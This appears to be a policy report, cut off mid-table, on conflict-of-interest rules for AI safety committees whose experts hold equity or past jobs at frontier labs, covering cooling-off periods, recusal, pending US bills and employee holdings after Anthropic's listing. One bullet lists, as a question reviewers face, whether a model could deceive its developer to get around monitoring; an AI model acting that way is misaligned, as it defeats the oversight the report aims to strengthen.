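# Conflict-of-interest rules for AI safety committees whose experts have ties to AI labs

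## What AI safety committees do and what conflict rules they face so far

An AI safety committee is a body that a statute creates or requires, with authority to review, delay or block the deployment of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The companies that develop these models are commonly called labs, though statutes usually call them frontier developers. Conflict-of-interest rules for such a committee govern what its members may own, where they may have worked, which decisions they must recuse themselves from and which jobs they may take after leaving. Several American laws and bills of 2026 contain early versions of these rules. Most apply to bodies with less authority than this: auditors that labs hire, boards that write standards but don't approve anything, and panels that advise an official.

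A committee that decides whether a model is safe to deploy needs members who can interpret the evidence, and most people who can do so learned how at a lab. Many of them left recently, and many still hold equity (any ownership stake in the lab, including shares, options and promised stock), often worth far more than a government salary. Excluding all of them would make the committee depend on the lab to explain the lab's own test results, but without any conditions on membership, people would be making decisions in which they have a financial stake.

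### What the committee has to judge

The evidence comes mostly in three forms. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Training evidence is the record of how the lab made the model: the data, the behavior that training rewarded, the intermediate versions, and anything the lab's monitoring detected during training.

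The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill for federal oversight of frontier models, contains a fairly complete inventory of the judgments involved. Its duties fall on labs and the outside assessors they retain, but a committee would face the same questions. The list below roughly follows that bill, with a few additions from the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a bill by U.S. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia.

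- Can the model do something catastrophic? The House bill sets the bar at a material contribution to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an unsupervised cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. Members need to know how people build evaluations and, above all, how hard the testers tried. A low score can mean a weak model or a lazy test.
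- Did the lab put its danger thresholds in the right place? Virologists, weapons specialists and security researchers have at least as much to offer here as machine learning researchers.
- Do the safeguards hold? The people to ask are those who have spent time breaking safeguards.
- Could the model evade its developer's control, or deceive the developer in order to get around monitoring? Answering this means reading training evidence, a skill that is hard to pick up anywhere except a lab.
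- Could somebody steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system? Ordinary cybersecurity expertise covers most of this, including the risk from the lab's own staff.
- Is the lab's internal use of the model safe? A model can do damage before any customer touches it. Members need a realistic picture of what labs let their models do in-house.
- Is a change to a released model large enough to need a new review? Publishing the weights or opening the model to fine-tuning (further training by customers) might be.
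- Did a fix work? A member has to tell a capability that the lab removed from one that no longer shows up in the tests.
- Do the benefits outweigh the risk? This is the House bill's actual standard for acceptable risk mitigation, and no technical training settles it.

Perhaps four of the nine require experience inside a lab: judging how hard the testers pushed, reading training evidence, knowing how labs use models internally, and checking whether a fix removed a capability or only hid it. Universities, security firms and public health agencies train people for much of the rest, so a mixed committee is possible. It still needs all four, because if it can't tell whether a model lacks a capability or the testers didn't try hard enough to find it, it has no reliable evidence to weigh when it reaches the question about benefits and risks.

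A private interest can most easily influence the last question, how much risk the benefits justify. Two honest experts can agree on an evaluation's score and still disagree about this. Nobody could show from the record that a member's shares changed their answer, and the member might not know either.

Deadlines make it even harder to do without the experts. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside assessor has seven days to say whether a lab's proposed fixes are adequate. An assessor who concludes that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds also has seven days to report it. If a model is determined to pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must be referred to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Warner's bill would give the National Security Agency access to a new model at least 21 days before release. Committee members can't learn to interpret a training run in that time, so they need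 to know how already. If the only member who understands the training method is excluded because of a conflict, the committee can't recruit another before the deadline.

### Money, loyalty and the next job

A committee member can have a financial stake in an AI lab, feel loyal to it after working there, or hope to work there later. One person can easily have all three conflicts, and a rule that addresses one may do nothing about the others.

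A financial stake is the easiest tie to find, because there is paperwork and someone can usually put a price on it. It includes unvested stock, which the employee has not yet earned a permanent right to keep. A member with shares in a lab may go easy on that lab, and also gains when the committee holds up a competitor. A rule that only keeps members away from decisions about the lab whose shares they own does not cover decisions about its competitors.

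Past loyalty is vaguer. It includes friendships with people at the lab and intellectual attachments. For example, a member may have helped design the evaluation that the lab now submits as proof of safety, and selling every share would not make that member a better judge of it. Someone who resigned from the lab in protest also has a history with it, which the lab's lawyers will bring up. A rule against "prior relationships" is therefore likely to cover the lab's critics as well as its friends.

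The hope of a future job at a lab is the hardest tie to regulate because it may exist only in the member's mind, without an offer or even a conversation. A member with a year left to serve can have this tie just because the labs are the best-paying employers in the field and the member doesn't want to upset them. An academic who has never worked at a lab or owned shares in one can have it as strongly as anyone.

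### The six tools

Drafters in other fields have settled on six main devices for dealing with such ties.

- *Entry cooling-off* is a minimum time between leaving a lab and joining the committee, or between leaving and voting on that lab's matters.
- *Divestment* means selling or giving up a financial interest so that it no longer creates a conflict.
- A *blind trust* is an arrangement in which an independent trustee manages and trades a member's assets without telling the member what the trust holds.
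- *Recusal* means staying out of both deliberation and voting on a matter in which one has a conflict.
- A *waiver* is written permission to take part in a matter despite a conflict. Good practice is to give the reasons, usually that the committee needs the person's expertise more than it fears the tie.
- *Exit cooling-off* is a minimum time between leaving the committee and working for a lab or representing one.

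Disclosure is not on the list because disclosing a tie doesn't remove it. But the other tools can hardly work without disclosure, since nobody can order a sale or a recusal over a tie they don't know about.

Drafts tend to go wrong in matching tools to ties. Divestment ends a financial stake but doesn't remove loyalty or ambition. An entry cooling-off period gives loyalty time to fade, which seems more likely for friendships than for convictions about which safety methods work, but a person who left a lab two years ago may still own the same shares. A blind trust preserves the owner's financial interest and hides what the trust holds, but only after the trustee has sold the original assets. An exit cooling-off period is the only one of these tools aimed directly at the next job, and it can deter candidates who read the clause when deciding whether to join the committee.

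Recusal can address any of the three ties, one matter at a time. How well it works depends on how many labs the committee oversees, and this field has unusually few frontier labs. On a committee that oversees five labs equally, a member who sits out one lab's matters misses a fifth of the work. If the rule also treats a competitor's setback as a benefit to the member's own lab, as it logically should for anyone holding shares, the member misses nearly everything. Recusal then amounts to exclusion, and the committee either makes the member sell the shares or grants waivers.

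### What current laws and bills require

States have passed frontier AI laws before Congress. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires the auditor who checks a lab to be free of financial interest. The two federal bills already mentioned are pending, and on September 29, 2026, the White House reached an accord that relies on independent board committees.

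| Text | Who makes the judgment | Rule on ties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside auditor | Auditor must be free of financial interest | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 | Outside auditor that the lab retains each year | No financial interest in either direction; pay may not depend on results; audit report lists staff conflicts | In House committee |
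| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Licensed independent verification organization | Independence from the AI industry as a condition of the license; details, including rules for staff, left to regulation | In House committee |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | AI Risk Board that includes experts affiliated with developers | Public disclosure, recusal, removal for breach | In Senate committee |
| White House accord | Board committees | Committees must be independent | Accord, not legislation |

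Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act bars an audit firm from auditing a lab if either has a financial interest in the other. It does not disqualify an individual auditor who owns the lab's stock. Instead, the firm's report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts they have, and the lab must publish that report with redactions. That may be tolerable for audit firms. The same clause would do very little in a law on committees, because it would not cover the financial interests that individual members hold.

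Section 5 requires a heavier review only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each must retain an independent verification organization, a private assessor with a federal license, which reports at least every six months on whether the lab's risk controls are adequate. Under Section 6, these labs need the annual auditor as well.

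The bill sets a few rules for the verification organizations and leaves the rest to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the regulations. The regulations must cover the organizations' funding and revenue, and must require them to audit their own staff and leadership for independence. To get a license, an applicant must have "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", and it can lose the license if that changes. This test is broader than the section 4 rule. A firm with shares in a rival lab would satisfy section 4 but might well fail this test. The lead assessor certifies in every report that the organization is free from conflicts, as the regulations define them. Subcontractors must meet the same requirements. Section 5 does not repeat the ban on pay that depends on results, though a regulator could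 add one.

The bill does not mention any of the six tools by name. It sets no waiting period in either direction, does not require individuals to divest, and makes no provision for trusts, recusals or waivers. An agency could add these rules by regulation, and Congress can reasonably leave such detail to it. The bill also leaves open the harder question of whether a researcher who recently left a lab counts as independent of the industry. The Under Secretary would have to decide this while also examining the researcher's technical qualifications, which the license application must describe. If the official reads both requirements strictly, very few applicants may meet both. Such a shortage could show up in the annual reports the bill requires from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit arm, which would cover how many organizations hold licenses, whether they can meet demand,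 and how independent they are.

Section 8 gives the power to stop a model to the Secretary of Commerce, not to any of these assessors. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The bill's closest equivalent to an expert committee is a provision for panels, each on one or more specific catastrophic risks, to advise on granting and revoking licenses. The regulations must specify how the panels are formed. The bill contains no conflict-of-interest rule for panel members, so any constraint would come from general federal ethics law, to the extent it applies to them, or from a regulation that the Under Secretary chose to write.

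Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would create an AI Risk Board of named individuals within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it deliberately includes people from AI labs. Five officials, including the directors of the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would each select at least one member. The Secretary of Commerce would then add outside members, drawn from technical experts affiliated with an AI developer, technical experts without such an affiliation, and evaluation specialists. Members would serve up to three years, renewable once, and would need a Top Secret clearance.

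The bill requires the board to adopt a written conflict policy rather than barring members with ties to AI labs. The policy must require members to publicly disclose all relevant financial and employment relationships, report actual or apparent conflicts, and stay out of deliberations and votes "from which they personally or their employer would directly and materially benefit." A member who breaks the policy loses the seat.

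It is doubtful that this recusal rule would catch many conflicts. The board decides how to test for dangerous capabilities and writes best practices, for instance on the format of model cards, the technical summaries that labs publish with their systems. If a lab's employee votes on which capabilities count as a serious risk, the result matters a good deal to the employer, but it applies to every lab at once. That makes the benefit hard to describe as "direct", so the employee can probably stay and vote. The test does not cover former employees with no remaining shares, since the lab is no longer their employer, or members who hope to work there next year. The duty to report appearances of conflict may reveal such ties without keeping anyone from voting. Members affiliated with developers also help choose replacements. When a seat falls vacant early, the chair nominates someone from the same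 category where practicable, and the members vote on the nominee.

This design is reasonably defensible. The board approves no releases, and a group that writes testing standards benefits greatly from members who test models for a living. Public disclosure and a mixed membership may be enough protection when a committee only gives advice. They would be weak protection on a committee that could block a particular lab's product, because far more money would depend on a single vote and would be far easier to trace to one company. The bill is therefore a useful model for the disclosure clause but a poor one for the recusal clause.

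The White House accord instead leaves the judgment to a committee of the company's own board, which is not a safety committee that a statute creates or requires. Under US stock exchange rules, a director can count as independent while owning the company's shares, because those rules mainly address independence from management. If the accord's committees follow that usage, their members could count as independent and still lose money whenever they delayed a release.

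Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes their bill to outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running. A board of AI experts would give that agency "independent scientific and technical advice." The summary gives no membership rules, so it is unclear whether the board's members must also be independent of AI labs. The bill has not become law.

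Congress could override state rules on AI auditing. California has gone further than audits. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party auditing and verification. Lawyers could dispute what "new" covers, but a broad reading would block the Illinois audit requirement and leave the state's rule on auditors' financial interests with no audits to govern.

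For now that is hypothetical. The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23, 2026. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Warner's bill, S. 5061, was introduced on July 21 and went to the Senate Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5061 (119th)*, 2026). A separate Senate measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which provides for an AI Safety Board, reached the floor. Warner asked the Senate on September 29 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

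Any of these federal bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, and other legislators are already preparing alternatives. On November 19, three House members published a framework for their own bill, described in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senate Democrats are debating how to get guardrails in place quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The legislators who write the next bills can still decide what the experts may own and how long ago they must have left a lab.

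## The financial and personal ties that frontier AI experts carry

Labs pay their staff heavily in equity. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, puts median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported data. Equity makes up 44–57% of that, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000. After four years an expert may hold several kinds of equity that are affected differently by resignation, so a rule that mentions only "stock" will miss some of them.

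### Equity and things that work like equity

The terms below are typical, though individual contracts vary.

| Interest | When the holder leaves the lab | Can the holder sell it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vested shares | Holder keeps them, unless the lab has a repurchase right | Yes, if the lab is listed and any lock-up has ended; otherwise usually only with the lab's consent |
| Unvested restricted stock units (RSUs) | Holder normally loses them | No |
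| Vested options | Holder must buy the shares by a deadline, often 90 days, or lose the option | Not the option itself, only the shares after buying them |
| OpenAI profit participation units (until 2025) | Holder kept vested units, though exit terms threatened this | Only in sales that OpenAI organized |
| Stake in a venture fund | No effect | Usually only with the fund manager's consent |
| Shares pledged to charity | Same as other vested shares | Same as other vested shares |
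| Spouse's holdings | Depends on the spouse's own job | Depends on the instrument |

An unlisted lab may control whether a former employee on a committee can ever turn vested shares into cash. Until a lab lists on a stock exchange, shareholders usually need its approval for each sale. Forge Global, a marketplace for private-company shares, handles no trades without the company's explicit approval. Some contracts also give the company the right to repurchase a former employee's shares, sometimes at a price it calculates. Once a lab lists, it loses most of this control.

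A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a lab's promise to deliver shares once conditions are met, usually continued employment. Unvested RSUs are mostly a problem for people who haven't fully left the lab. A researcher on leave may still be vesting, and a lab can agree to speed up vesting for someone who goes into public service. The law should treat either arrangement as a payment from the lab. Unlisted companies often deliver shares only if the company also goes public or is bought. A person who has worked the required years may therefore leave with no shares but still receive some if either happens later.

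An option is a right to buy a share at a price the lab fixes when it grants the option. Employees who leave the lab have 90 days to use their options, so one who joins a committee within that time has to decide whether to invest in the lab while reviewing its models.

Until 2025 OpenAI paid staff largely in profit participation units, an unusual form of pay that gave them a contractual claim on the future profits of its for-profit arm. Employees could not sell the units on an open market and had to wait for OpenAI to organize a tender offer, a sale at a set price to buyers it had approved. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation and replaced the units with ordinary stock. Ganz and Koch still include the units in their list of equity-like pay, next to RSUs and options. It is probably safer to define equity as any right whose value depends on a lab's value or profits,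 because a list of named instruments could miss new ones.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special Class E share for employees other than the cofounders, which carries votes on a few matters but no economic rights. A ban on "financial interests" would not cover this share, while a ban on owning "any share" would treat it the same as shares that carry economic rights.

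### Funds, charities and family

It can be hard to find out what a stake in a fund is worth. The actor Ashton Kutcher's venture firm put $435 million into Anthropic, and *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) values that investment at around $7 billion. Kutcher's share of the firm is not public. An expert who once advised a fund in return for a share of its profits could have the same problem on a smaller scale, and may not know which labs the fund has invested in.

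Shares in other technology companies also give experts some exposure to AI labs. When Anthropic listed, seven companies bought about $26.0 billion of its stock in a private sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the chip maker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Google's shares belong in the inventory anyway because it is a frontier lab. For someone with a modest holding in Micron, the indirect stake in Anthropic is tiny. NVIDIA's shareholders probably have more at risk from labs buying fewer chips than from NVIDIA's stake in one of them. The law needs a minimum amount below which such holdings don't count, or nearly everyone with a retirement account will have a conflict.

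A pledge to give shares to charity shouldn't reduce what a committee member has to disclose, because the donor owns the shares and can change their mind until the transfer happens. Anthropic's seven cofounders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the pledge is voluntary and revocable. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

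A committee member who has given away their shares in a lab can truthfully report owning none, but may still have an interest in the share price. If the shares went into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, the member may care about its balance almost as much as about their own savings. Anthropic also matches employee donations by up to three to one. If the match comes in shares, a gift of 100,000 can become 400,000, and a fall in the price then costs the donor's chosen causes four times as much.

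A spouse's equity is a more ordinary problem, but selling it may not resolve the conflict. If the spouse works at a lab, the household can't sell unvested equity and receives more each time a grant vests. The conflict ends completely only if the spouse changes jobs. The federal criminal law on officials' financial conflicts counts the interests of a spouse or minor child as the official's own, but it does not mention unmarried partners, so a committee's statute might do better to refer to the household.

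### Ties that are not equity

Consulting fees are the simplest ties to judge because they have a date and an amount. Research grants are harder because the money often goes to a university or nonprofit and also pays for other people's work. Compute credits, which give free or discounted use of a lab's models or hardware, may never appear as income, but an academic's whole research program can depend on them.

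Independent evaluators also depend on labs for access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that labs usually let outsiders see non-public information only under one-off contracts, and that the public rarely sees the terms. Labs can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what its writers may publish. An evaluator who angers a lab might lose access needed for the next study. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to face cooling-off periods in both directions. But a disclosure form limited to money would not show that a lab can withdraw access. The form needs a separate line for contracts that give the committee member or their employer access to unreleased models.

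A person can also have a say in running a lab without owning any of it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the company's directors, and the company intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested". A trustee could therefore pass every test based on shareholdings despite having helped to choose those directors. Advisory boards raise the same problem to a lesser degree.

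Experts may also have informal offers to return to a lab. A manager may tell a departing researcher that they would be welcome back without naming a date or salary, which leaves no document to attach to a disclosure form. It seems reasonable to ask committee members to report any discussion of a future role, including one they turned down, but not every friendly remark.

Former employees usually remain bound by confidentiality agreements too. These can protect legitimate secrets, but they can also stop a committee member from explaining to colleagues why a lab's test results look odd. Non-disparagement terms are worse for a reviewer because they forbid criticism of the company even when it uses only public information. OpenAI's former exit agreements combined such a term with a threat to the departing employee's equity.

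### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and forbade them to reveal that they had made it. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk equity that he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth. The *New York Times* later reported its value as around $1.7 million.

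The journalist Kelsey Piper made the terms public in *Vox* in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it. Piper then published company documents signed by Altman that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel former employees' equity or exclude them from tender offers. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms unless the promise was mutual, and it removed the terms from its standard exit papers.

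In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former lab employees published an open letter asking labs to give up such agreements and to let staff raise concerns about risk. California has since protected some disclosures about catastrophic risk under its frontier AI law, SB 53. Existing whistleblower statutes still do not explicitly cover equity, as Ganz and Koch explain, although courts would probably let a successful claimant recover equity lost to retaliation. They recommend writing that right to recover equity into law, and making confidentiality agreements unenforceable where they block a protected disclosure.

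That would help a whistleblower more than a committee member. A member who writes that a lab's safety case is weak isn't necessarily reporting a danger or a breach of the law, so the opinion may not count as a protected disclosure. If a non-disparagement agreement is secret, the member also can't list it on a disclosure form without breaking it. A statute could address both problems by making these terms unenforceable against anything a member says or writes for the committee, and by requiring the member to disclose them. It might also bar a lab from responding to a member's committee work by cancelling or buying back their equity or excluding them from a share sale.

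### What the holdings are worth after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026, put a public price on the equity of several thousand potential candidates. Its roughly 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion at the offer price, a mean of about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) derives these figures by adding the 1.77 billion shares under option and the 1.03 billion under RSUs in the company's final prospectus, multiplying the total by $83, and dividing by the number of staff.

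Most employees hold far less than the mean. The investment firm Hill estimated that up to 2,800 of them had more than $10 million, which would put the median a little above $10 million. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* (Fore, 2026) cites Hill figures showing that 598 employees who aren't founders had at least $100 million each. CNBC counted at least 400. If the 2,200 people between $10 million and $100 million averaged $30 million, and the remaining 2,500 averaged $4 million, they would together hold about $76 billion, leaving two thirds of the total to the 598. Those 598 are mostly early hires, who have also had the most time to learn how the lab trains its models. The committee's most useful candidates may therefore have much more at stake than the typical employee.

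The $232 billion also includes about $85 billion in RSUs whose holders had not yet worked long enough to receive the shares on the day of the listing. An employee who resigned to join a committee would normally lose them. The total does not subtract tax or the roughly $5.2 billion that employees would have to pay to exercise their options. It also excludes shares that employees already own outright, so it is too low for some early staff. A larger figure of about $433 billion has circulated, but it includes the seven cofounders and uses the first day's closing price.

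Suppose a committee member holds 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the $83 offer price that Anthropic (2026) announced. That is somewhat less than the estimated median holding. If the committee blocks a deployment and the share price falls 5%, the member loses $415,000, more than a senior federal official earns in a year. A member with $100 million in shares would lose $5 million.

When a share price falls, option holders can lose a larger proportion of their holding's value than shareholders do. The difference is small for an average holder at Anthropic, where employees' options have an average exercise price of $2.91. But a hypothetical recent hire with 100,000 options at $80 could make $300,000 before tax by exercising them at a share price of $83. If the shares fell 5% to $78.85, exercising them would bring in nothing.

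The 5% figure is an assumption, since no government has yet blocked a model from a listed company whose main business is frontier AI, but it isn't extreme. Anthropic closed at $97.17 on its first day and was at around $88 by November 23, a drop of more than 9% in ordinary trading. On 100,000 shares, that is a loss of over $900,000. A holder might reasonably decide that the effect of one committee vote would be lost among such swings, or might worry about it a great deal, and the rest of the committee couldn't tell which.

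### How many candidates each exclusion removes

No official body counts the people who could serve on a safety committee. This report's estimate of their number starts from Anthropic's 5,300 employees and otherwise relies mostly on assumptions. A legislature could replace those assumptions with survey data.

Suppose the frontier labs together employ 20,000 people, about four times Anthropic's headcount, and that one in ten, or 2,000, has trained, tested or secured a frontier model closely enough to judge another lab's work. Suppose also that another 300 with this experience have left and haven't joined a different lab, and that there are 200 more people at independent evaluators, 200 at government institutes and 200 academics. The last three groups total 600, the size of the whole technical AI safety field in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, so these estimates are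 generous unless the field has grown quickly since then.

| Rule, added to those above it | Current lab staff | Former lab staff | Evaluators | Government institutes | Academics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusions | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 2,900 |
| No current lab staff | 0 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 900 |
| US citizens only | 0 | 150 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 390 |
| At least two years out of a lab | 0 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 90 | 250 |
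| No lab equity in the household | 0 | 25 | 70 | 30 | 80 | 205 |
| No lab money, credits or access contracts for two years | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 110 |

The table includes a citizenship row because Warner's bill requires a Top Secret clearance, which normally goes only to US citizens. Ganz and Koch note that people without US citizenship make up a large part of the AI workforce. The table assumes that half of each group qualifies, except for the government group, where it assumes a fifth because Britain has one of the largest institutes.

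The two-year rule removes two thirds of the remaining former staff. It also removes a fifth of the evaluators, a quarter of the government researchers and a tenth of the academics, since some of them came from labs. For example, none of the 48 authors on Brundage and colleagues' paper lists a frontier lab as an affiliation, but at least four used to work at OpenAI. The equity rule then removes half of the former staff still in the pool and about a tenth of everyone else. The final rule removes a fifth of the former staff, about 70% of the evaluators and half of the academics.

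If one in ten of the 110 would accept the job and its salary, the committee has 11 people to choose from, about two of whom are former lab staff. Doubling every starting number raises the pool to only 22. The pool is also much smaller for any particular skill, such as reading training evidence.

The number of people each rule removes depends on the order of the rows. The equity rule removes only 25 former lab staff in the table because the two-year wait has already removed most of the people with shares. It would remove 75 if it came before the wait. Dropping only the wait would leave 60 former staff at the end instead of 20. Keeping the wait but letting people sell their shares, instead of excluding them, would leave 40.

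Resignations could enlarge the group of former staff. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On October 8 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged others to do the same in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If 100 experienced people followed that advice, the group of former staff would grow by a third. Kokotajlo left OpenAI long enough ago to satisfy a two-year wait, but anyone who resigned in response to Bengio would have to wait until at least October 2028.

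## How long an expert should have been out of a lab before appointment

A researcher who left a lab last month may have helped train the model the committee is reviewing and worked with the people who wrote its safety case. After an entry cooling-off period of a year or two, some of those people have left and the lab has replaced the model, so the researcher is less likely to be judging their own work or a close colleague's.

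A waiting period does not remove the conflict created by shares an expert still owns, so the European Medicines Agency (2024), which evaluates medicines for the EU, treats past jobs and financial interests separately in its policy on competing interests. An expert who owns shares or restricted stock units in a drug company cannot take part in the agency's work at all, but selling them lifts that restriction immediately. Former employees of a drug company face restrictions for three years, whether or not they owned its shares. An AI statute could sensibly do the same, requiring a waiting period after lab employment and the sale of any lab equity.

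### Barring the person or barring the matter

A legislature can keep people off the committee until a waiting period ends, or it can appoint them at once and bar them from their former lab's matters. The second option sacrifices far less of an expert's work. Suppose a member joins the day after leaving a lab and serves three years, the longest single term in Warner's bill, on a committee that oversees five labs equally. A one-year bar on the former lab's matters excludes the member from a fifth of the work for a third of the term, or about 7% of the total. A two-year bar excludes the member from about 13%.

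If an expert must wait two years before appointment, the committee loses two years of that expert's work. It may well lose the expert altogether, since candidates need a job in the meantime and the best offers will come from other labs. Under the earlier assumptions about the candidate pool, a two-year wait cut the number of eligible former lab staff from 150 to 50, whereas barring them only from certain matters would leave all 150 eligible.

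Letting experts join straight from a lab, provided they sell their shares and sit out decisions about that lab, has two weaknesses. The committee may lose a scarce skill just when the lab's model comes up for review. The new member can also vote on rival labs from the first day. They no longer profit from a rival's setback, but they may still believe that their old colleagues do safety better than anyone else. That bias seems tolerable on a mixed committee, and many experts who never worked at a lab share it.

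### The American rules

Federal ethics law mostly bars people from working on particular matters rather than from being appointed. The general rule is 5 CFR 2635.502, which appears with worked examples in the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025). It applies to executive branch employees who have worked for a company within the last year, including as a director, consultant or contractor. If that company is a party to a matter, the employee must consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. If so, the employee stays out of the matter until one year after resigning from the company, unless an agency official authorizes them to take part. A reputation for honesty doesn't count in the employee's favor.

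The official has to find that the government's interest in having the employee on the matter outweighs the damage to public confidence. The factors include how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the employee would have, and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. In one example, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission comes from a brokerage that the agency is investigating for insider trading. The official may be unable to justify putting that person on the investigation, but might let them review one of the brokerage's routine filings. A safety committee could similarly keep an expert from voting on a former employer's new model but let them check that lab's routine paperwork.

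The one-year rule covers only a "particular matter involving specific parties", such as a contract, an investigation or an application, and not legislation or general standards. This is a serious gap in a field with so few companies. A committee might write a standard for models above a capability level that only one lab is close to reaching, and a person who left that lab a month ago could help draft it. An AI statute should treat a standard as a particular matter involving a lab if it would constrain only that lab in the near future.

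A separate rule, 5 CFR 2635.503, requires government employees to recuse themselves for two years after receiving a "covered payment" from a former employer. A covered payment is cash, an investment interest or anything else worth more than $10,000 that the employer decided to pay after learning that the person was a candidate for a government job or had accepted one. Payments under an existing program don't count if the program treats people entering government no better than others who leave the company. For example, if a company's board votes to give an extra $50,000 to a vice president who is about to become an ambassador, that bonus is a covered payment, but regular severance is not.

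The two years run from the date of the payment. A nominee who receives the money a month before being sworn in must stay out of the former employer's matters for one year and 11 months after taking office. The agency head or a delegate can waive the rule in writing, but only by finding that the payment was too small to make a reasonable person doubt the recipient's impartiality. Just 121 shares would exceed the $10,000 threshold at Anthropic's offer price, so a lab that accelerated vesting only for staff entering public service would almost always trigger the rule.

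Presidents have often added longer periods through ethics pledges. John F. Kennedy was the first to set ethics rules for an administration by executive order, and almost every president since has issued a pledge or guidance, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm*. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 13989* (2021) barred appointees from matters involving their former employers for two years. Donald Trump's first-term pledge had the same ban, according to the National Law Review. Biden's version also covered most meetings with a former employer about official business, unless the subject was general and the meeting was open to all interested parties.

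The Biden pledge counted its two years from appointment, and applied to any employer the appointee had worked for in the two years before that. Someone who left a lab 23 months before appointment would therefore have to avoid matters involving the lab until 47 months after leaving, while someone who left 25 months before appointment would face no restriction under the pledge. Counting from the date of departure, as the one-year rule does, avoids this discrepancy.

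The pledge barred registered lobbyists for two years from working at an agency they had lobbied, or on the specific issues they had lobbied about elsewhere. That may be a good model for a lab's lobbyists, since a safety committee doesn't need their skills. But the pledge bound only full-time appointees, so it probably would not have covered a committee of part-time experts.

It also no longer applies, because Trump revoked it and had not replaced it by February 2026 (Headley, 2026, *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets "revolving door" restrictions lapse*). Anyone who wants more than the legal minimum now has to bargain over individual nominees. In June, for example, Senator Elizabeth Warren sought stricter recusal terms and tighter limits on later jobs for Erich Hernandez-Baquero, a former Raytheon executive nominated to a senior post buying equipment for the Space Force (Novelly, 2026,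 *Space Force acquisition nominee faces ethics scrutiny over defense industry ties*). A safety committee's waiting period should be in its statute, so that a new president can't immediately cancel it. A state committee would need its own rule, because the federal ones cover only federal staff.

### Europe's graded restrictions

The European Medicines Agency uses a single period of three years from the end of a person's role with a drug company, but what the person may do during that period varies. The table gives the main rules. A rapporteur is the member who leads the assessment of a particular medicine.

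| Past tie to a drug company | Committee chair | Rapporteur | Ordinary member |
|---|---|---|---|
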